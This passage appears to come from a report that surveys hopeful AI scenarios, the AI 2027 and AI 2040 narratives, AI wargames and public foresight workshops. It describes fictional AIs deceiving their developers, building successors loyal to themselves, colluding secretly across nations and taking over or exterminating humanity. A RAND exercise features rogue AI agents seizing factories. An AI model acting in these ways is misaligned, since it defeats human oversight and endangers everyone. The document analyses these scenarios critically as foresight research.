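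The obvious danger in hopeful scenarios is wishful thinking. A singularity that advances at the optimum rate gives nobody anything to do, whereas a dividend fund has to be paid for every year. The Future of Life Institute's favourite example is *Star Trek*, from the 1960s, yet it observes that the promise of technology to solve our most pressing problems has yet to have much effect in the real world. It concludes that we need more positive stories, but sixty years of *Star Trek* could equally suggest that a lack of imagination was never the main obstacle.

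The second premise, that hopeful descriptions are scarce, was more convincing before the programme and others like it began producing them. *Being Human in 2035* (2025), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports the views of 301 experts, who expected mostly negative change in nine of twelve human traits. But they were not a random sample, and their pessimism doesn't prove the premise. The 2022 contest alone produced 144 entries. Foresight makes a narrower, more defensible claim for *AI Pathways*, that people often mention Tool AI and d/acc but rarely work them out in detail.

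Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the new descriptions are good ones, and somebody has to decide what counts as good. *Democratising Risk* criticises a "techno-utopian approach" on which failing to realise humanity's full potential is a catastrophe, and preventing it is an overwhelming duty that can justify exceptional actions. It regards definitions based on expected value as more abstract versions of the same approach. Cotton-Barratt and Ord can reply that "value" in their definition means whatever we care about, but people care about different things. A permanent ban on AGI might, for example, guarantee a comfortable life on earth. Someone who rates that life at 90 out of 100 would lose little by the ban, but someone who thinks nearly all the value lies in settling other galaxies might rate it at 1, and would have to call the ban an existential catastrophe.

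Foresight has partly answered this by publishing two paths and inviting criticism of both. Its choice of judges is less open. The programme's staff pick the finalists for the meme prize, and the Foresight community votes for the winner. The people consulted on *AI Pathways* came largely from AI, other research and technology projects, so the scenarios reflect what such people find attractive, which might differ from what a nurse or a farmer would choose.

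Hopeful pictures could also make people careless about risk. Duettmann answers that fatalism stops people from acting too, and the online course includes a lecture by Anthony Aguirre on existential risk. The Tool AI scenario partly guards against carelessness, because its good outcome depends on declining to build something dangerous. A two-minute video about the benefits could easily leave that condition out. Foresight could test this by showing the video to some people and the full scenario to others, then asking both groups whether they would support limits on AI agents.

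## How narrative AI forecasts end: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The scenarios in *AI Pathways* stop short of AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, has published two stories that put dates on events and continue through AGI to superintelligence and the society that follows. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and had millions of readers, including the American vice president, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in their notes to an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026. The endings matter more than the dates for anyone trying to picture life after AGI, although most of the argument about *AI 2027* has been over its dates.

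### How the two endings came about

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the content of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. According to its introduction, the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

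Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and each period only had to follow from the one before, which is the reverse of backcasting. The method is honest, but it can miss the most likely outcome. Suppose a government has a 40 per cent chance of racing ahead and a 20 per cent chance of stopping for each of three different reasons, all of which lead to a treaty. An author who always picks the most likely next step will write about the race, even though a treaty is more likely, at 60 per cent.

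AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the first as a forecast, and in it everybody dies. They then wrote a second, which went through several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. For this one they asked what would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same point. The second ending is therefore a conditional scenario whose good result the authors fixed in advance. The website gives the two endings equal prominence, but the authors never claimed they were equally likely. They don't recommend either ending, though they think slowing down is a better choice than racing.

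AI 2027 branches in October 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that does research better than any person, and some of the company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The race ending

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. By the middle of 2028 officials nearly always accept Agent-5's advice. It directs factories in special economic zones, where the government has waived most regulation, and by the end of the year they make a million robots a month. In 2029 America and China agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish.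 But the two old AIs, neither of which cares about people, have struck a bargain with each other.

For a while this looks like success. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and the world is more stable than ever. Most people either collect a luxurious basic income or pretend to do their jobs. Anyone who is still frightened can enjoy astonishing new entertainment or post angry messages, which everyone ignores.

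By 2030 the robots are running out of room, and Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then uses drones to hunt down the survivors. Because it stores scans of the victims' brains, AI 2027 says in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people died. By 2035 rings of satellites circle the sun, and laboratories and data centres cover the earth. Creatures bred from humans, about as close to us as corgis are to wolves, sit in offices all day and approve of everything they see on their screens.

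The office creatures are the best piece of worldbuilding in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, training leaves Agent-4 with a jumble of drives, mostly for doing impressive research and gaining resources, and the creatures satisfy some of them. This absurd detail shows how an AI could keep the form of what it learned from us but lose the purpose. In Tegmark's terms, the world is Conquerors with a very small element of Zookeeper.

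### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 off and, over the next few months, build AIs whose reasoning they can read. The president merges the leading American AI companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. An enlarged committee takes charge, with five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4, which obeys the committee.

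China's AI is misaligned too, and it secretly offers to betray its government in return for resources in deep space. The two AIs agree on terms, and a new system, again called Consensus-1, enforces them. Around 2030, a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections in China. Countries join a world government that has United Nations branding but is plainly under American control.

Life in this world is comfortable and slightly sinister. By 2029 there is fusion power, cities are clean and safe, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Governments depend on revenue from the AI companies, much as oil states depend on oil. Some people have makeshift government jobs. Others shop, turn to religion or take up simpler ways of living. Everybody can use their phone to consult a superintelligent adviser, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics".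 The government has a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly restricts itself to real crime. Some people become trillionaires and bid up the price of Manhattan penthouses, but even they rank below the handful of people who control the AIs.

The happy result depends on that handful. In its short summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls this a "committee takeover" and says that the committee, thankfully, uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world. Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI, and enough of them insist on a fairly even contest in the 2028 election. These safeguards protect the members from one another, but they do much less for everyone else if the members agree.

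A footnote to AI 2027's race ending explicitly draws a parallel between those who hold power in the scenario's two endings. It calls them "conditioners", C. S. Lewis's term for people with the power to decide what all later generations will be like. The conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending and the committee in the other.

The two endings also contain a paragraph about work that is nearly identical apart from the name of the AI. In both, AIs in government manage the transition so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced, tax revenues soar, and politicians become unusually generous. The repetition is presumably deliberate, since a treacherous AI would imitate a loyal one. It is unsettling because somebody who lost a job in 2028 and liked the compensation couldn't tell which ending they were living in. But it also shows how little society matters to the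 plot, since the same description fits whether humanity is about to be saved or killed.

### A plan in place of a prediction

The announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes this second story as a recommendation. It sets out what its authors think should happen, and they call it the least bad plan they know of. According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt wrote it with four people who had co-written *AI 2027*. In the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

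Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but isn't a co-author, explains the ground rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America has unusual foresight and makes only good decisions, while everybody else behaves as they naturally would and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. This is a better rule than the Future of Life Institute's requirement that everything turn out well, because it limits the good luck to America's foresight and decisions, so readers can see what is assumed and judge whether it is too much.

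One reader commenting on the announcement argued that the plan needs American politicians to have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, even though most of them treat China and AI as separate subjects. The same reader asked why a government facing furious voters wouldn't take over the AI companies, which would be simpler to explain and probably more popular than a treaty. That's a good question, particularly since the president in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does something close to it.

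The main events, as Alexander and Rodriguez and Cox summarise them, are these:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | America and China agree to regulate AI jointly and to let each other inspect their data centres |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared limit on AI capability in step, and people everywhere can use the resulting systems |
| 2032–33 | Annual economic growth reaches about 85 per cent |
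| 2033 | Americans start to receive a citizen's dividend of $25,000 a year each |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI that matches or beats the top human experts |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work |
| Around 2040 | Governments hand certain ultimate powers to AIs they have come to trust, and superintelligence soon follows |

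The dividend rises 64-fold in two years because the government ties it to the supply of computing power. Most other goods become so cheap that ordinary prices stop being a useful guide, and the dollar figures allow for that. Some things would still be out of reach for most people. If all Americans have $1.6 million a year, a Manhattan penthouse will cost far more than that. People in other countries get less than Americans. According to a commenter on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the only reason for the difference is that the authors apparently thought it unrealistic for America to share equally, even if it made only good choices.

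Growth this fast would itself be dangerous. Alexander imagines America growing by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent. If their economies started at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, and China might act before the gap grew that wide. In this scenario, countries therefore limit themselves to one doubling a year and confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. The zones keep the 200-storey factory away from people's houses, whereas similar zones in the race ending of *AI 2027* spread until they cover the planet.

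In the podcast interview, Kokotajlo describes what 2036 and 2037 might feel like. Material needs are more than met. Robots have built new apartment buildings, and anyone who wants a nice home can have one. Several companies in several countries offer equally good AI, so it has become a commodity, and regulation makes its contents as transparent as a food label. He is much less sure about the social side, but he expects today's political factions to disappear and new ones to form around quarrels we wouldn't recognise. He expects many of the ideas to come from AIs.

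Kokotajlo expects social change to speed up, but by less than the AIs' speed would suggest, because people would still change their minds at human speed. If AIs outnumbered people and thought a hundred times faster, a simple calculation would give centuries of social change per year. A year at the slower pace he expects would still bewilder the people living through it, though it would seem terribly conservative to the AIs. Cowen also expects slow human adaptation to delay the transition, but he describes nearly everybody working during it, while Kokotajlo describes hardly anybody working.

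In the scenario, AI forecasters with a record that voters can check create the political will for all this by persuading the public which policies will work. Alexander himself calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy". Wagner's finalist world in the 2022 contest used much the same device.

The handover around 2040 divides government into two layers. Elected or appointed leaders still make policy, but AIs control what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes the nuclear weapons. If somebody stages a coup and orders a launch, the AI refuses. Real constitutional crises are harder because they usually involve two sides who each claim to be the lawful government. An AI that refuses illegal orders would have to decide which side is lawful, and in doing so it would be making policy of the most important kind.

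Unlike most normative scenarios, this one comes with probabilities. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does happen. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe. They are personal judgements that nobody can check, but they make the plan hard to mistake for a forecast.

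### Who gets the galaxies

The plan covers what happens after superintelligence in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander says the authors kept this material out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. This material has caused the liveliest dispute about the kind of society the plan would produce.

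*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post of July 2026, objects to the way the scenario ends. As the critic describes the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can trade them for assets on earth. Those who were rich before AGI buy up other people's galaxies, which makes one decade's wealth distribution permanent and leaves an underclass that is rich by 2026 standards but can never catch up. The critic ranks this world somewhere in the top 5 per cent of the futures they expect and would be grateful for it, but doesn't think anyone should call it tolerable.

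The critic argues in part that the inequality is about length of life rather than luxury. A hundredth mansion adds little to anyone's life, but usable energy keeps people and computers running, so an owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as an owner of one. The argument is ingenious, but I doubt it would persuade many people who owned a galaxy.

Even if a person used up a star every billion years, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would last that person 10<sup>20</sup> years. The argument holds only if the last of those years is worth as much as the first.

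The argument about incentives is stronger, because it applies now. If people believe that whatever they hold when AGI arrives will fix their position permanently, they have every reason to grab what they can, take reckless bets and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The critic points to the supplement's own warning that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position. The critic also worries that, as the claim spreads, "a permanent underclass is fine if everyone is rich" will be shortened to "a permanent underclass is fine".

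The first of the critic's two remedies is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell their part of space, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years. American law already treats most pension rights this way. The critic contrasts this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade. The comparison is imperfect, because many Russians badly needed the money and people on $1.6 million a year would not. But people might be no better at valuing a galaxy than Russians were at valuing their shares, and they could never undo the sale.

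The other remedy is to hand out space in stages. People would divide up everything within 1,000 light-years now, and some later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. The opening round would then matter much less. If stars were spread evenly, the first shell would hold a thousandth of everything within 10,000 light-years, and in the flat disc of our galaxy it would hold closer to a hundredth. People could also correct one round's mistakes in the next. The supplement includes a similar, tentative idea, in which a tenth of the resources goes out now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth would go out in ten billion years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also lists delaying decisions about space as one way to keep humanity's options open.

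Commenters on the post pointed out that if later rounds give shares to each person, people could copy themselves to collect more. The critic suggested counting all the copies as one person. That would be reasonable on the first day but much harder to defend after the copies had lived separately for a thousand years, and Hanson's clans would surely challenge it. Another commenter thought the critic had been too generous to the epilogue, arguing that very unequal property is never stable because those who have more use it to change the laws and take the rest.

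Some people reject the premise that anyone will own galaxies. *On owning galaxies* says it shows a huge lack of imagination to expect that property rights will survive and that AI shares can one day be exchanged for galaxies. A commenter replied that an AI might follow its instructions as its makers intended, without redistributing anything, so surviving property rights are one possibility worth considering. Maintaining those rights would take some work, because, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out, news that somebody has cheated could take an extremely long time to reach their other trading partners across space. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests a requirement for all probes that people send to settle other systems. This supports the criticism in *On owning galaxies*, because property rights that need a rule on every spacecraft would plainly be something people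 had chosen.

The authors' closest reply, which concerns the epilogue as a whole, came in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*. One of them wrote that by this stage people should mostly hand such problems to the AIs, which might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of them. The authors included concrete solutions to sketch what the results could look like. On that reading, the galaxy market is an illustration, but it is part of a document that makes recommendations, so the critic's worry about how officials will read it still stands.

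### Why the detail runs out

*AI 2027* has an entry for nearly every month of 2027. Both endings have one entry for 2029 and one for 2030. The slowdown ending stops there, while the race ending adds a glimpse of 2035. A footnote to the slowdown ending says that life will probably change much more dramatically by 2035 or so, and refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*.

AI 2027 explains its thinning detail by comparing the prediction of AIs more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. This is Vinge's wall again, but it explains only part of the loss of detail. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result, which fits the race ending, where the outcome is definite and the route is vague. In the slowdown ending, people are still alive, with familiar appetites and a basic income, so the scenario could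 have gone on describing them as Hanson and Cowen do.

The plot probably does more to explain why *AI 2027* ends where it does. Both of its branches are about who will control superintelligence, and the suspense ends once that is settled. Even the date in the title of *AI 2040* was chosen partly for the story. Alexander says the AIs begin their rapid self-improvement soon after the handover for "narrative flow", and that if they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

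Detail also starts arguments. Another footnote to the slowdown ending lists decisions that the government would have to make:

- how to allocate property in space
- what rights digital minds should have
- whether people may upload their brains and make as many copies as they like
- whether they may use AI to convert their neighbours, or to make sure their children never lose their faith
- what the government may keep secret indefinitely

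The footnote answers none of these questions, though the answers would determine what kind of society it was. In 2026 the team tried to answer the question about space, and within days somebody accused them of making a permanent underclass acceptable. A vaguer ending would have exposed them to less criticism, but it would also have been much less useful.

### More than two endings

The two endings of *AI 2027*, one bleak and one hopeful, can easily look like the only possibilities. *AI 2027* says that many other branches were explored and that it describes one of many possible futures. Even so, Alexander sums up the likely outcome in *AI 2027* as "oligarchy or extinction", and Rodriguez and Cox describe the endings in much the same way. They may not believe that nothing else could happen, but they are unusually well-informed readers, and casual readers are even less likely to remember the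 branches that nobody wrote up.

The two endings are also more alike than they first appear. Both include superintelligence by the spring of 2028, a treaty that AIs negotiate without people's knowledge, robot factories, a basic income and rockets leaving for space. In its list of lessons, the AI Futures Project says that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, yet both branches end it with a deal. Neither includes AI that falls short of expectations, or a world where many rival systems keep competing for decades.

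The AI Futures Project has tried to widen the choice of scenarios. On its *About Us* page, it offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and lists three earlier ones that would have qualified: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. *AI 2040* also includes shorter scenarios for other plans, among them Plan S, in which governments hold off superintelligence for much longer. In a discussion thread about the project's work, one of the authors said that these shorter scenarios trail off and end ambiguously. A reader asked why Plan S left out efforts to make people more intelligent, which the reader thought was the purpose of the extra decades. The author replied that this seemed less important to them than to others, and that a world could become better or worse prepared in many ways.

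The most obvious missing ending is one where people slow down and it doesn't work. In *AI 2027* the committee votes to slow down in October 2027, and by January researchers have an AI that is aligned and more capable than the one before. In July 2026 Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why the problem couldn't be fixed that quickly. Kokotajlo was incredulous that anyone would expect to do it in three months, and said it would probably take more than a year. So by his own estimate, the hopeful branch needs a lot of luck after the vote as well as before it.

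## Role-played exercises and wargames

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, so they could decide how each member of its committee voted. In a tabletop exercise, by contrast, different people play the president, the company and the rival government, and each has to act without knowing what the others will do. Armies have taught strategy with such games since the late eighteenth century, beginning in Prussia, and several groups now run games about AI.

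### One turn at the table

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe their role-playing game, in which each player takes a role, such as a head of state or the chief executive of a technology company, and tries to bring about the world that person would want. Each turn represents one or two years. The players negotiate, then choose some actions that everyone sees and others that only the umpire sees. The umpire decides which actions succeed, sometimes using a random number, and describes the new state of the world.

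After four to eight turns, the players and umpire hold a debrief. The umpire reveals everything that was hidden. The players judge how well they achieved their roles' goals, and say what surprised them and which rulings they thought were wrong.

In a hypothetical turn, the American president publicly proposes a treaty on AI safety, while the head of an American lab secretly puts four researchers on a new project to make AI safe. The umpire rolls one die for each researcher. If a single six is enough, the project has about a 52 per cent chance of success, compared with 17 per cent for one researcher. China's defence minister uses an action to spy and learns that the project exists, but not what it is for. On the next turn, China rejects the treaty. Everyone learns the project's purpose in the debrief.

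### Players who keep racing

Intelligence Rising, the game that Avin and his colleagues describe, began in 2018 without fixed rules. They tested it at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 people at each. Players chose their own roles and could try anything they had time for. To keep players realistic but not timid, the umpire suggested that one in ten of their actions be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in real life.

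That freedom made the games hard to compare, so the designers also built a stricter version with eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of America and China, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation divides a limited supply of AI talent between research and products, and must master earlier technologies before pursuing later ones. A measure called "world chaos" tracks global instability.

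In almost all the games, players kept putting everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even when they couldn't say what it would be good for and when earlier advances had already proved dangerous. Some were so overwhelmed by the number of research options that they picked one at random. Avin and colleagues admit that the rules are partly responsible for this, but think real decision makers could have the same trouble if AI speeds up AI research.

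They also found that players usually needed some cooperation on safety to reach a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily when they started early or all recognised the same danger, such as an unsafe system nearing completion. A shared danger could even lead them to forgive earlier spying and sabotage.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw lessons from the games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent party questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), they reported that technology firms in the games generally end up racing one another, and stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments in the games that believe they are falling behind sometimes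 use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

It is more interesting when people playing an AI company drift into hypocrisy without a script than when a novelist invents a hypocritical company, which is easy to do. But these findings come from the recollections of people who ran the games and decided what worked in them, so they are weaker evidence than a record of how often each thing happened.

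The AI Futures Project's game starts much closer to superintelligence. It lasts four hours, with 8 to 14 players, and opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this point in the scenario because it is the last one that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. After it, governments might consider extreme moves.

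The team has run the game more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most games end when somebody develops superintelligence, which doesn't always do what people intended. Some governments cede power to the leading company through inattention. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate into a third world war. The two endings of *AI 2027*, which the early games informed, are less varied, since both avoid a major war.

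### A committee that doesn't know who attacked

RAND's "Day After" AGI exercises are shorter and require no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 10 to 16 players spend two hours as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group on a crisis, and the players recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players have to reconsider their response.

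In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In the first turn of every game the players argued about who was to blame, because each answer called for something different:

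| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

America could not easily mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was guilty, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

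All four groups also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. The exercise can show how members of one government might argue with each other, but it can't show whether Beijing would respond, because nobody played China. Every participant sat on the same American committee, and the scenario's writers had fixed what happened outside it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a version of a second scenario, which had no attack. Players first hear that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has built something it considers AGI and asks the government for help. Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about the danger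 to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. All the players had to decide how much to believe the claims, because the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against an ordinary pandemic.

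*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute.

Rich Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the total in the hundreds.

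### What a second player adds

Some evidence suggests that role play predicts decisions in conflicts better than thinking alone. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast such decisions. Both experts and novices did very poorly when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real parties' decisions.

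An author writing both sides of a negotiation knows what each side wants and has to remember not to let the other side know it, while players don't have to pretend. Avin and colleagues cite other experiments in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role. Real officials probably have this bias too, and a lone author may forget to include it.

The exercises also show how other people slow things down, which a story can leave out. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to shut down the robots, but they didn't know which systems were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad. Fitting every networked product with an off switch in advance raised worries about security and civil rights. In Two Moonshots, players who thought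 the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

Players' choices and dice rolls often lead to something other than the most likely next step, so games can also reach outcomes that an author working step by step, as the *AI 2027* team did, would skip. Sometimes one unlikely event makes the next much more likely, and a group may reach an outcome that none of its members would have proposed at the start.

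Published accounts cover the conditions under which cooperation succeeds more fully than how often it succeeds. Even a reliable success rate would apply only to games with similar rules and players. Players can keep a treaty for six turns in one afternoon, representing six or twelve years in the story, without having to win an election or explain the treaty to a successor.

### Whose beliefs decide the outcome

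If an umpire rolls dice to decide whether a superintelligence is safe, the number of good endings reflects the umpire's opinion of the odds. Over 30 games that reach superintelligence, an umpire who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of safety will produce about 9 good endings, and one who thinks the chance is 70 per cent will produce about 21, even if the players do exactly the same things.

Avin and colleagues say that the results of their free-form games depended heavily on the umpire's worldview. They tried to keep it accurate by following AI research, and players could object during the debrief. Fixed rules make such beliefs easier to inspect but don't remove them, since somebody still has to decide which technologies lead to which others. The designers also made technology advance quickly in the game, partly to make it more dramatic, and they warn players about this at every debrief.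 A game that reaches AGI by 2035 is therefore not evidence that AGI will arrive by then.

The same problem affects policy advice. Sarma and colleagues point out that telling a decision maker an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't help much, because the figure doesn't show whether a particular action would change the odds. Players in a game can try the action, but the umpire decides the result, so a minister who watches a treaty work in a game has mostly learned that the umpire thought it would work.

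There are also too few runs to support percentages. If three of 30 games ended in a world war and all 30 were independent, the true rate under those rules could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. But the games aren't independent, because they share designers and a starting position, and many of the players have probably read the same books and essays. The AI Futures Project's games also helped to shape *AI 2027*, which now supplies the game's starting position, so further games that resemble the story will only weakly confirm either.

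Of the 50 people in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only seven were current or former senior decision makers. The third run had no senior decision makers. The fourth was much better, with three senior decision makers and eight current or former government staff. But even a former deputy secretary who recommends moving against China in the exercise knows that nobody will die and that the meeting will end after two hours.

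Girven says the aim of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", and most of these objections matter less by that standard. The most reliable results may be those about the present. When experienced officials can't list the infrastructure they would disconnect first, that is worth knowing, however unlikely a robot insurgency is. Some of the plans that seem to be missing may exist in offices where none of the participants has worked.

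### Starting after AGI

For anyone interested in life after AGI, the main drawback of these games is that they stop too early. The AI Futures Project's game usually ends with superintelligence. RAND's "Day After" games, named after an older RAND method, are set only 12 to 18 months ahead, and players are told to assume a world much like today's unless the scenario says otherwise. In Two Moonshots, nobody claims to have built AGI until the second turn.

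This is partly because role play suits some situations better than others. Avin and colleagues say it works well when there are large changes, unclear options, conflict, and outcomes that depend on several parties' decisions. A race to build AGI meets all of these conditions, but ordinary life ten years later might not. They also admit that their ability to stage a realistic game set in the politics of 2050 or 2100 is limited. Players know roughly what a defence secretary does today, but not which jobs will matter by then. A person playing a superintelligence is also limited to moves that a human can think of.

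One of the early free-form games got as far as 2035, with three players as the presidents of the US, China and the EU. Unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. China was about to found a small city on Mars. Several sources had told the New York Times that AGI existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. The game covered only the first days after AGI became known.

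The 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit came closer to a game that starts after AGI, because its participants played people living in the worlds they had built. A more competitive version seems possible. Avin and colleagues regret that their game gives players only powerful roles, and think role play could be adapted for others. An umpire could take the French town from the beginning of this report, say what the machines provide and how large the computing dividend is, and let the players fight over how to share it. The umpire would need to know only what the AI supplied and who could turn it off, not how it worked. The players would need different experience too, since a retired bus driver would probably play Inès's grandmother better than a former deputy secretary could.

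## Workshops with the public

In a participatory futures workshop, researchers or officials ask people with no special knowledge of AI to imagine a future society and say what they want from it. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) contrasts this with foresight organised from the top down, and argues that involving marginalised groups reduces bias. The hope is that including a wider range of people will produce more varied visions of the future. The evidence for this is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from studies of AI that already exists or seems close. Very few researchers have asked the public about a world after AGI.

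### From the invitation to the analysis

Organisers recruit a mixed group and brief them on the technology. They then offer a prompt, which may be a question, a story or an object from an imagined future. Participants work out what that future would be like, often by writing a story together, and may then backcast, which means working backwards from the version they prefer to the steps that could lead to it. Afterwards the researchers sort what people wrote and said into themes.

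The choice of prompt strongly affects a workshop's discussion. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a session in which European Commission staff gave participants four backpacks, supposedly left behind by young Europeans from 2040. Participants had to work out who owned the backpacks from their contents, which included a cross-species communicator, an "emotional sync patch" and some silver soap. They could then question the owners, four characters voiced by AI. The objects led to much better conversation than the characters did. The characters' answers were sometimes so specific that they left little to imagine, and talking to them began to feel like an interrogation.

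The staff also asked which policies would help these future citizens. Participants said it was hard to design policy for people whose values they didn't know, which is a fair objection to a lot of planning for life after AGI. They wanted reassurance that the futures weren't arbitrary. The staff had based the objects on early signs of change in the present, which probably made them more believable and less strange.

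*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) deliberately avoided seeking consensus among participants, because seeking it can suppress minority views. This preserves their disagreements, but an official who reads the results still has to choose between the competing views.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) describes workshops about AI agents that stand in for managers. The researchers recorded and transcribed the discussions, and treated them as a different kind of evidence from the stories participants wrote. A story about an AI boss that phones at three in the morning doesn't by itself show whether the writer fears this, expects it or is making fun of their present boss, but the discussion might. The participants' stories mostly exaggerated or rearranged familiar office life, so they were better evidence about work now than about work in 2045.

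### A day of what-ifs

Some of the best-documented workshops took place in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024 and were about generative AI, which produces text and images. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 people took part in Nigeria and 23 in each of the other countries. The sessions lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) summarises the wider project, which reached 284 people in six countries and also covered facial processing, such as face recognition by the police, but not AGI.

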